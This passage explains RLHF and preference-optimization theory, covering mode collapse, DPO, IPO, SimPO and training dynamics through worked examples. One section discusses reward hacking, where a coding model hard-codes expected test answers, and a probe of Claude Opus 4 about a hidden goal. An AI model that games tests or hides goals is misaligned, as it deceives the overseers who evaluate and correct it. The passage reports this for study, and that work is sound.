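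In the second test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered creative requests. On new prompts, a separate reward model gave MARA's answers an average score of 1.45, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE. Reversing the order of the two policies in the KL penalty raised MARA's score to 1.60. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 for GRPO, 4.14 for MARA with the usual penalty, and 4.62 for MARA with the reversed penalty. The difference between 3.96 and 4.14 is within the margin of error. On a measure of differences in meaning, neither version of MARA beat GRPO, and all the trained models scored below the untrained one.

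In the last test, on drug discovery, training with MARA produced slightly more unique high-scoring molecules than training without it on each of two tasks (6,834 against 6,569, and 5,635 against 5,433). Broader structural variety was about the same.

### Training can collapse further than the optimum

The number task also shows that the shape of the optimum can't be the whole explanation. Because 1 and 2 received the same reward, the optimum preserves the odds that the reference model gave them, yet ordinary training nearly always eliminated one. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was likelier at the start, but some produced only 2s. The formula rules out that reversal when the rewards are equal.

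*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the policy gradient itself. The expected change in an output's logit scales with the output's probability, so when two outputs have the same above-average reward, the more probable one's logit is expected to rise more.

Suppose outputs X and Y have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02 and a reward of 1 each, and a single wrong output has the remaining 0.78 and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.22. One exact update with a step size of 1 raises X's logit by 0.156 and Y's by 0.016, which moves the odds of X over Y from 10:1 to 11.5:1. If very small updates continue until the wrong output's probability is 1%, the odds reach about 170:1. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 10:1, but only weakly when beta is small.

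Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their theorem only covers exact updates to a separate logit for each outcome, with no penalty in the objective. A network whose outputs share weights may not follow it closely. Their remedy divides each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of samples. The policy then settles at probabilities proportional to reward, so X and Y become equally likely. On a simulated grid with four equally good regions, this cut the error in the learned distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method requires a way to tell when two outputs have the same outcome, which is easy for whole numbers but hard for essays. *MaD-RL* (2026) also counts outcomes, but rewards the policy for matching a target distribution that the developer specifies.

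The network's limits are another possible cause. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the optimum approaches a filtered reference model as beta approaches zero. This filtered model gives wrong answers zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of right answers. A network that can't represent this distribution may behave quite differently.

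In Dymetman's toy example, a policy writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence is correct if the first and last digits match. The policy chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it chooses the last without access to the first. At beta 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At beta 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the filtered reference model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences.

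*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising the usual objective minimises KL(policy ‖ optimum), which weights outputs by how often the policy produces them, so it barely penalises the policy for missing a good output. KL(optimum ‖ policy) penalises every omission heavily. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible policy can reach the same optimum in either direction, so the choice matters mainly when the policy can't reach it. Dymetman's toy policy can't, and minimising KL(optimum ‖ policy) kept more variety in its outputs. But only 39% of the resulting sequences were correct, barely better than the reference model's 35%.

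### Preference collapse

Preserving the reference model's odds can be a fault when people disagree about what they like. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider questions with no single correct answer, such as which drink to suggest. They propose that a model should give answers in proportion to people's preferences, so if 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, it should suggest coffee 60% of the time when choosing between the two.

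When beta is 1, the optimal model's odds are people's odds multiplied by the reference model's. If the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time, the trained model suggests it 93% of the time. If 70% of people prefer tea but the reference model suggests it only 1% of the time, the trained model suggests tea 2.3% of the time. Both results may occur even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form, in which a minority's preferences almost disappear.

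The prior that Korbak and his co-authors wanted to preserve is a bias here. The reference model's odds are worth keeping if they contain information that the comparisons lack, as they might on a factual question. For a choice of drinks, they may reflect only how often each drink appeared in the training text.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. This is limited evidence of lost opinions, because a model can suggest tea, for example, in thousands of wordings, and the odds between two particular texts don't show how often it suggests tea overall.

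Their mathematical solution replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, −log of the output's probability. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other regularizer exactly matches the reward model's preferences. Used alone, this bonus made a 1.3-billion-parameter model write unnatural text, because there was no longer a penalty keeping it close to the reference model's ordinary language. The version they recommend uses the bonus only for responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch, measured as a KL divergence, from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2.

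### New abilities, or old ones more often

If training only reweights what the reference model could already write, it may seem unable to teach anything new. Researchers test whether it can by giving a model many tries at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any try succeeds. Dymetman cites several studies, including Yue and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved success on a single try but reduced it over many tries, sometimes below the base model's. Dymetman takes this as a sign that training concentrates probability on a narrow subset of existing solutions.

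An invented example with two problems shows how both changes can happen at once.

| | Chance per try, easier problem | Chance per try, harder problem | Average success, one try | Average success, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 59% |

The formula for the optimum cannot explain the drop on the harder problem. With right-or-wrong rewards, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1 / beta) on every prompt, so success over any number of tries should rise. If success falls on a problem used in training, the policy is not at the optimum. If it falls only on new problems, the cause is how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't cover. Either way, the trained model isn't simply a Bayesian update of the original.

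Training doesn't have to reduce success over many tries. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) used a different measure of distance from the initial policy, estimated on samples from that policy. In its experiments on mathematics and database queries, success improved on both single and multiple tries.

Evidence on whether later training creates abilities is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. They also cite one by Donoway and colleagues in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. Reinforcement learning can create abilities in some settings, since networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without training on human games.

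The distinction is also partly a matter of degree. Suppose a reference model solves a problem once in a trillion tries. With beta at 0.04, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(25), about 72 billion, which raises the success rate to nearly 7%. Mathematically this is reweighting, though anyone testing the two models would say the second had gained an ability. Training would almost never sample a success, so in practice the improvement would have to come through easier problems or partial successes that the model already produces.

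A model that gives less varied answers to a question has not necessarily lost knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can preserve more of a model's earlier knowledge than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the supplied examples, however unlikely the model was to produce them, whereas reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs the model already produces and can leave the rest alone.

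### Observations that could tell the descriptions apart

Much of the familiar evidence fits all four descriptions. Suppose a coding model starts writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The model may be pursuing reward. Earlier rewards may have strengthened a habit of taking shortcuts. The reference model may have given such programs a small probability, which a high reward then multiplied. Or training may have selected a character who cuts corners. The same four explanations fit a model whose answers become longer or more flattering.

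Turner's definition suggests a sharper test, in which a developer offers a model reward without the task or the task without reward. The developer could also tell the model that the scoring rule has changed, without training it further. A reward seeker should adapt at once, while a model acting on habits that past rewards strengthened should behave as before. Adapting would not be conclusive evidence of reward seeking, since a model that follows instructions might treat the new rule as one more instruction.

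A model's statements about its goals are weaker evidence. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training after pretraining encouraged this goal, and think it likely that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text.

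The Bayesian reading predicts that two outputs with equal rewards will keep their original odds relative to each other. The number task results contradict this for the models trained on that task, but not for the optimal policy. The character account predicts that effects on unrelated prompts will depend on what the training examples imply about their writer, and the insecure-code results support this. Turner's account is harder to test, because it doesn't specify which computation produced an output and therefore which one the reward will strengthen. If a trained model consistently chose reward over completing the task, that would count against Turner's conclusion, but few other results would.

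More than one description can be true of the same model, because they apply to different things. The Bayesian reading describes the optimum, and Turner's account describes how updates change the weights. A network could fall short of a Bayesian update, have habits reinforced by past rewards, and still simulate a character, possibly one that seeks reward.

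## 2023: updating directly from pairs of outputs

The formula that gives the optimal policy for any reward under the KL penalty can also be rearranged to give a reward for which any chosen policy would be optimal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling outputs during training.

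### The derivation

With Q for the reference model and Z for the rescaling constant, the best policy is

P*(output) = Q(output) × exp(reward / beta) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

reward = beta × log( P*(output) / Q(output) ) + beta × log Z

This doesn't look useful at first, because nobody can compute Z. But Z is the same for all outputs to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. When we subtract the rejected output's reward from the preferred output's, the two copies of beta × log Z cancel:

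chance of preferring w to l = σ( beta × [ log( P*(w) / Q(w) ) − log( P*(l) / Q(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred output and l is the rejected one. The quantity in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much more log probability the preferred output has gained than the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

This holds for the three summaries. At beta 1, the optimum raises the probability of the concise summary, A, from 0.20 to 0.471 and lowers that of the inaccurate one, C, from 0.30 to 0.0956. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.857 for A and −1.143 for C. These differ by 2, which is A's reward of 1 minus C's reward of −1. Each logarithm is below the corresponding reward by log Z, which is 0.143.

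In practice P* is unknown, so DPO puts the policy being trained in its place and adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. The loss, averaged over all comparisons, is

−log σ(beta × margin)

This is the loss for training a reward model, with beta × log( P(output) / Q(output) ) as the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that score the implicit reward. They prove that if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, then for every reward there is a policy whose implicit reward predicts the same preferences. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO in effect chooses the constant that makes Z equal 1.

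For each pair, the algorithm needs four numbers, the log probabilities of the two outputs under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its two log probabilities in advance.

### What one update does

The slope of the loss with respect to the model's weights is

−beta × σ(−beta × margin) × ( slope of log P(w) − slope of log P(l) )

Training moves the weights against this slope, which pushes towards a higher log probability for the preferred output and a lower one for the rejected output. The middle factor is the probability, under the policy's implicit reward, that the judge would choose the rejected output instead. It starts at 0.5, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.12 when beta × margin reaches 2 and to 0.018 at 4. At −2 it is 0.88. Training is therefore affected most by pairs that the model has in the wrong order, and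 little by those it already separates well.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's text degenerate, probably because a log probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted update can keep pushing the rejected output down indefinitely. The factor falls slowly when beta is small. At a beta of 0.1, their default, it falls to 0.12 only after the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's has grown about 485-million-fold. For outputs of 200 tokens, a relative gain of about 10% per token would be enough.

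Suppose a judge prefers summary A to summary C, and each summary has its own logit. As in the REINFORCE example, raising log P(A) changes the logits of A, B (the padded summary) and C in proportion to 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Lowering log P(C) changes them in proportion to 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. Together, these add up to 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. With beta and the step size both at 1, the factor of 0.5 makes the changes +0.5, 0 and −0.5.

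The table compares this step with a plain imitation step, which raises log P(A) and does not use C. The imitation step size is 0.5, chosen so that P(A) rises by a similar amount in both.

| | Before | After a DPO step | After an imitation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, concise (preferred) | 0.200 | 0.326 | 0.315 |
| B, padded (not compared) | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.412 |
| C, inaccurate (rejected) | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.273 |

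After the DPO step, the margin is 1 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. The weighting factor is now 0.27, so the next step will be about half as large. Nearly all the probability A gained under DPO came from C, whereas most of its gain under imitation came from B, which nobody had judged. Imitation also made C more likely relative to B.

In experiments on Reddit summaries, training the starting model to imitate the preferred outputs did not significantly improve it. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People comparing summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

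In a test where the true reward was a sentiment classifier, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. The evidence on dialogue is weaker. The team tested a publicly available PPO model, but it did no better than a 2.8-billion-parameter model with no preference training, so they compared DPO with picking the best of 128 samples instead. The two performed about equally well. The largest models in the experiments had 6 billion parameters.

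### A proof for independent logits

In the example, the preferred output became more likely. This always happens when each output has its own logit and the step raises the preferred output's logit by some amount d, lowers the rejected output's by d and leaves the others alone. The new probability of the preferred output is

P(w) × exp(d) / S, where S = P(w) × exp(d) + P(l) × exp(−d) + (total probability of all other outputs)

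The old probabilities sum to 1, so S is a weighted average of exp(d), exp(−d) and 1. The largest of these is exp(d), and the rejected output has some probability, so S is less than exp(d). The preferred output's probability is therefore multiplied by a number greater than 1. By the same reasoning, S is greater than exp(−d), so the rejected output always becomes less likely.

The update divides the probability of every other output by S, so those probabilities fall if S is above 1 and rise if it is below 1. S is above 1 when P(w) × exp(d) exceeds P(l). In the example, these were 0.330 and 0.300, so the padded summary's probability fell slightly. With a smaller step of d = 0.1, it would have risen slightly, to 0.504.

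The proof covers one comparison at a time. If a batch contains one pair in which A beats C and five in which B beats C, B's logit rises five times as much as A's, and A can become less likely even though it won its only comparison.

More importantly, a real language model computes the logits of all its outputs from shared weights, so they aren't independent. An update for one pair therefore also changes the probabilities of other outputs, and making the rejected output less likely can make the preferred one less likely too. The proof doesn't cover such models, and in practice their preferred outputs often do become less likely.

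### What a low loss guarantees

The loss depends on the policy only through the margin. A low loss on a pair therefore guarantees that the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's has risen relative to the reference model. Wills and colleagues call the corresponding measure contextual preference accuracy. It is the rate at which the policy has shifted this ratio in the direction of the judge's choice, with half credit when the ratio hasn't changed. They use a standard result about logistic losses to show that

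shortfall from the best possible accuracy ≤ square root of (2 × excess loss)

where the excess is measured from the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. An excess loss of 0.005 thus limits the shortfall to 10 percentage points.

This guarantee covers only the change from the reference model, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Suppose the reference model writes the rejected output 20 times as often as the preferred one. Training that reduces this to five times as often counts as a success on this measure. At beta 1, the implicit reward then gives the judge's choice a probability of 80%, even though the model is still more likely to write the rejected output.

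Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often the stronger property holds. Their measure, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred output the higher probability. It was below 60% for most preference-trained models on common datasets. The table gives their results for four models on one of these datasets. The ideal figures are the median accuracies that perfect training would achieve over a range of values for beta.

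| | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The ideal figures are high because perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds by

(share who prefer w / share who prefer l)^(1 / beta)

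If 70% of people prefer w and beta is 0.1, this factor is about 4,800, enough to turn odds of 1 to 20 into about 240 to 1. In practice, training stops long before the odds change that much. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the run they describe in most detail, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one by the time the loss on new data was lowest.

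They also prove how low the loss on a pair must go before the preferred output becomes more probable than the rejected one. If the reference model's log probability for the rejected output is higher by c, the loss must fall to −log σ(beta × c). At beta 0.1, if the reference model makes the rejected output 20 times as probable as the preferred one, the loss must fall to 0.555, not far below its starting value of 0.693. But the log probabilities of two long outputs can easily differ by 50, and then the loss must fall to 0.007.

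Low ranking accuracy doesn't by itself mean a model is bad. Preferred outputs are often longer, which tends to lower their probability, so adjusting for length raises ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't recommend the measure as a test of quality. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's outputs rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but that rate fell.

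### Reading the policy token by token

The derivation of DPO treats a whole output as one action. *From r to Q: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss for a policy that chooses one token at a time. It uses the Q-function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected total future reward after taking an action in a state. This Q is unrelated to the Q used above for the reference model. Under the KL penalty, the best policy at each token is a softmax of the Q-function's values divided by beta. A language model's token probabilities are already a softmax of its logits, so we can read its logits, multiplied by beta, as the values of a Q-function.

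Because log probabilities add up over tokens, the implicit reward splits into a contribution from each token:

beta × log( policy's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token )

For the best policy, each token's contribution equals its own reward plus the change it makes to the expected future reward. Adding up the contributions over an output cancels all the expected future rewards except the one at the prompt. Both outputs start from the same prompt, so that term cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, as Z did.

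Suppose that, partway through a summary, the reference model gives a wrong salary figure a probability of 0.30 and the trained policy gives it 0.01. With beta at 0.1, that token contributes −0.34 to the summary's implicit reward, while a word with the same probability under both models contributes zero. Training on comparisons of whole summaries could therefore teach the model which words were at fault.

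In one example from *From r to Q*, a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer had the wrong salary and the wrong position. The tokens stating these errors received low implicit rewards, while the other tokens scored about the same as in a correct version of the summary. The paper gives only a few such examples and no success rate. A low score is also ambiguous, because a token can score low either for being a mistake or for making a later mistake more likely.

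The theory also implies that the most likely output of an ideal DPO policy is the one with the highest reward, provided that the reward includes beta times the output's log probability under the reference model. The researchers tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and extends the most likely ones. Keeping five improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which the researchers interpret as over-optimization of the implicit reward.

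### When the policy cannot express the reward

The formula for P* assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution, but a real network can't, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible outputs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit reward the network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. This happens even when judges follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and the data are unlimited, so it is a separate problem from preferences that no set of scores can fit.

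The example has three responses, here called R, S and T, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, t, and gives R, S and T probabilities proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1. Raising t favours R and lowering it favours S, but no value of t can raise the probabilities of both relative to that of T.

Judges prefer R to T 73% of the time. If the data contain only that comparison, DPO at beta 1 fits it exactly by setting t to 1. This is the worst direction to move, because it lowers the probability of S, the best response.

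| | R (reward 2) | S (reward 3) | T (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparisons of R with T | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparisons of R with S | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| Best policy under the KL penalty | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |

The last row shows what reinforcement learning could achieve with the same one-number policy and an accurate reward model. Reinforcement learning evaluates the outputs the policy produces, so it accounts for what happens to S. Neither more data nor a better optimizer would help DPO here.

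Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty keeps these numbers from absorbing anything that should change the policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the method approaches the reinforcement learning solution when beta is large, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

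They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

### Learning from two weak outputs

Because DPO learns from the difference between two outputs, neither has to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on pairs of responses from weaker models. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5. Training the same model to imitate the preferred responses instead lowered its average to 56.1.

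A simpler experiment shows the mechanism. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per response, and the team trained copies of it on responses with two or three such sections.

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
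| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards writing three sections, which was fewer than before. DPO pushed it towards writing more, and the examples set no upper limit, because a comparison shows which output is better but not how far to go in that direction. The result of 81.1 is also a warning, because the model had learned to turn almost every word into a heading.

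Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had built their comparisons from the responses of much larger models and used GPT-4o to choose the best ones, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always treated the larger model's response as preferred. When they trained Tülu 3's supervised starting model on these pairs, it matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks. The preferred responses had to be at least roughly as good as the model's own. Above that threshold, the size of the quality gap within each pair mattered most.

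### IPO and SimPO

Most preference datasets record a single choice for each pair, so every pair looks unanimous. DPO's loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of beta. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this as the reason for identity preference optimization (IPO), explaining that DPO can overfit the comparisons and ignore the KL penalty when preferences are nearly certain.

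IPO replaces the reward in the original objective with the policy's average chance of winning a comparison, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the resulting loss as

(beta × margin − 1/2)²

The loss is lowest when beta × margin is 0.5 and rises if the margin is larger. When judges disagree about a pair, the best margin is smaller. The table gives the best value of beta × margin for a single pair under each loss.

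| Share of judges who prefer w | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

IPO still controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can fit IPO's comparisons perfectly and still have an unlimited KL divergence from the reference model, because the comparisons don't determine the probabilities of outputs that weren't compared.

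*SimPO* (2024) makes a different change, removing the reference model altogether. It scores an output by beta times its average log probability per token and requires the preferred output to win by a set amount, gamma. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the score and the loss, which amounts to

−log σ( beta × average log P per token of w − beta × average log P per token of l − gamma )

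A low loss now means that the preferred output has a higher probability per token than the rejected one, which DPO doesn't guarantee. The preferred output may still be less likely as a whole if it is longer. For example, a preferred output of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a log probability of −10.5, while a rejected output of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a log probability of −4.5.

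The evidence on whether to keep the reference model is mixed. *SimPO* reports better results than existing methods across its training setups. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that when the comparisons describe the change needed to get from the reference model to the intended policy, DPO's log ratio is the only form of score that recovers that policy. On artificial data built to meet this condition, DPO came closer to the target than SimPO and three other methods. They also conclude that real instruction-following datasets fit this condition better than the alternative, in which the comparisons describe the finished policy directly. The two results are compatible because *SimPO* measured the quality of a model's responses, while Won and colleagues measured the distance to a known distribution.

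## From 2024: what one comparison changes elsewhere

A preference update is computed from two outputs, and the model will almost never write either of them again word for word. Training is useful only because the update changes shared weights, which also changes the probabilities of other outputs, including answers to prompts that no judge has seen.

### One update, seen from another prompt

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of a single update into three factors. If the algorithm updates the model on example u, the log probabilities at another example o change by approximately

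change in log π(o) = −step size × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G(u) is the direction set by the loss, with one number per token. For imitation training, it equals the model's current probabilities with 1 subtracted at the target token. The minus sign in the formula reverses this direction, so the target's logit rises and the others fall.

K(o, u), called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's outputs on the two examples depend on its weights. For one logit at o and one at u, each weight contributes the product of the two logits' slopes with respect to that weight, and K is the sum of these products. The sum is large when the same weights affect both logits in the same way. Two texts that seem unrelated to a reader can have a large K.

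A(o) depends only on the current probabilities at o. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by those probabilities, from each logit's change, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

The DPO step on a concise summary preferred to an inaccurate one changed the logits of the concise, padded and inaccurate summaries by +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Suppose that for a second article the model writes these three kinds of summary with probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and that K passes on 40% of each logit change. The second article's logits then change by +0.2, 0 and −0.2. The average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities, is −0.04, and subtracting it gives log probability changes of about +0.24, +0.04 and −0.16. Exact calculation gives new probabilities of 0.126, 0.620 and 0.254. Concise summaries of the second article are now about a quarter more common, although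 nobody has judged any summary of it.

For a real response, the formula applies at each token position and adds up the influence of every token in the training example. DPO contributes two such sums, one pushing towards the preferred output and one pushing away from the rejected one. A third output therefore tends to do better if the network treats it as more like the preferred output than the rejected one.

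The formula ignores terms that depend on the square of the step size, so it describes one small step. To extend it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, and they checked this assumption in experiments.

A small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits illustrates the formula. An update on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the answer "4" for other images of 4s, but also for similar-looking images of 9s, where "4" is wrong. It has little effect on images that look different. Over many updates, the two classes keep influencing each other, so the trained network gives "9" a noticeably raised probability for an image of a 4. The same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5.

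### What spreads between responses

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in language models by training models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from preference datasets. During training, they tracked the log probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, whose probability rose throughout. Rephrased versions, the rejected responses and even unrelated English sentences also became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. Early in training, updates that make the preferred responses more likely also raise the probability of other normal English text because it is similar to them. As the model learns the preferred responses, the updates weaken, and the other responses become less likely because probabilities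 must sum to 1.

The exception was preferred answers to other training questions. Their probability kept rising even under the wrong question, because the model was learning each answer under its own question and some of that learning carried over. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as a cause of one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. However, they measured the probabilities of whole answers to other questions and did not count factual errors in what the models wrote.

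During DPO, rephrasings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although neither had appeared in training. The preference therefore generalized to outputs with similar content. Ren and Sutherland attribute the drop in both groups to a "squeezing effect" that moves probability to the model's most likely outputs.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning and splits K into two parts. One part is the inner product of the two contexts' feature vectors, the lists of numbers that the last layer turns into logits. The other depends on how the weights of the earlier layers change those features. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and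 0 means they are perpendicular.

When feature vectors point in similar directions, the inner-product part hardly distinguishes one context from another. If an output containing the token "Certainly" earns a positive reward, this part of the update raises the probability of "Certainly" relative to every other token in other contexts too. The model has to learn when the word is appropriate through the remaining part of K. Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and less varied, since the outputs sampled are mostly those that are already probable, and training makes them more so. With a baseline, however, outputs with below-average rewards have the opposite effect, so the argument explains only part of the loss of variety.

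### Which preferences a model learns first

A dataset usually contains many preferences, such as for politeness, accuracy and brevity. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) shows that a model trained with DPO learns some of them faster than others. Im and Li asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whether it would say various statements, and trained it to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a given persona and "No" to those that didn't. Each persona had 500 statements of each kind.

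Im and Li call a preference more distinguishable when the average feature vectors of its "Yes" and "No" statements are further apart. The loss fell quickly for highly distinguishable personas and slowly for the others. Of the five personas they plotted, "subscribes to Buddhism" was the most distinguishable and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" the least.

When the model learns several preferences together, the first update is proportional to the average of their difference vectors. A preference's difference vector is its mean "Yes" vector minus its mean "No" vector, and the inner product of this vector with the average gives the progress on that preference. For example, if two preferences have difference vectors (4, 0) and (−0.5, 1), the average is (1.75, 0.5), so progress is 7 on the first and −0.375 on the second. The first update therefore makes the model slightly worse at the second,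 less distinguishable preference.

That setback can be temporary. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, so the preference that fell behind has more influence later, unless training stops first. In Im and Li's experiments with two personas at a time, the model learned the persona with the higher calculated priority faster, and a larger gap in priority led to a larger gap in loss.

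The theory covers only one-word answers and updates to the last layer. If it carries over to full responses, it gives another reason to expect models to learn obvious traits such as length before subtle ones such as accuracy.

### Where along a response the signal falls

An update can also affect some parts of a response more than others. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that reinforcement learning gives no training signal, on average, at positions after the text has determined the property being judged. The proof concerns harmfulness, but its mathematics applies to any score for a complete output.

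The expected score after a token is the average score the response would receive if the policy finished it from there. Young shows that the training signal at a position is the covariance between this expected score and the slope of the chosen token's log probability. If every possible next token leads to the same expected score, the training signal is zero.

Suppose a user asks whether a shop opens on Sundays, and the reward is 1 if the answer begins with the correct "Yes" and 0 if it begins with "No". If each opening has probability 0.5, the expected change in the logit of "Yes" under the policy gradient formula is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. After "Yes", a full stop has probability 0.4 and a comma 0.6, and the reward is 1 either way. The expected change in the full stop's logit is therefore 0.4 × (1 − 1) = 0. Single samples may still raise or lower that logit, but these changes average to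 zero.

An early token often makes a particular score likely without settling it. Young proves that, in that case, the size of the signal at a position is limited by the square root of the variance in expected score that the token there causes. Suppose half of all responses pass a test, and the first token changes the chance of passing to either 90% or 10%. The total variance is 0.25, of which the first token accounts for 0.16. The later tokens together account for the remaining 0.09.

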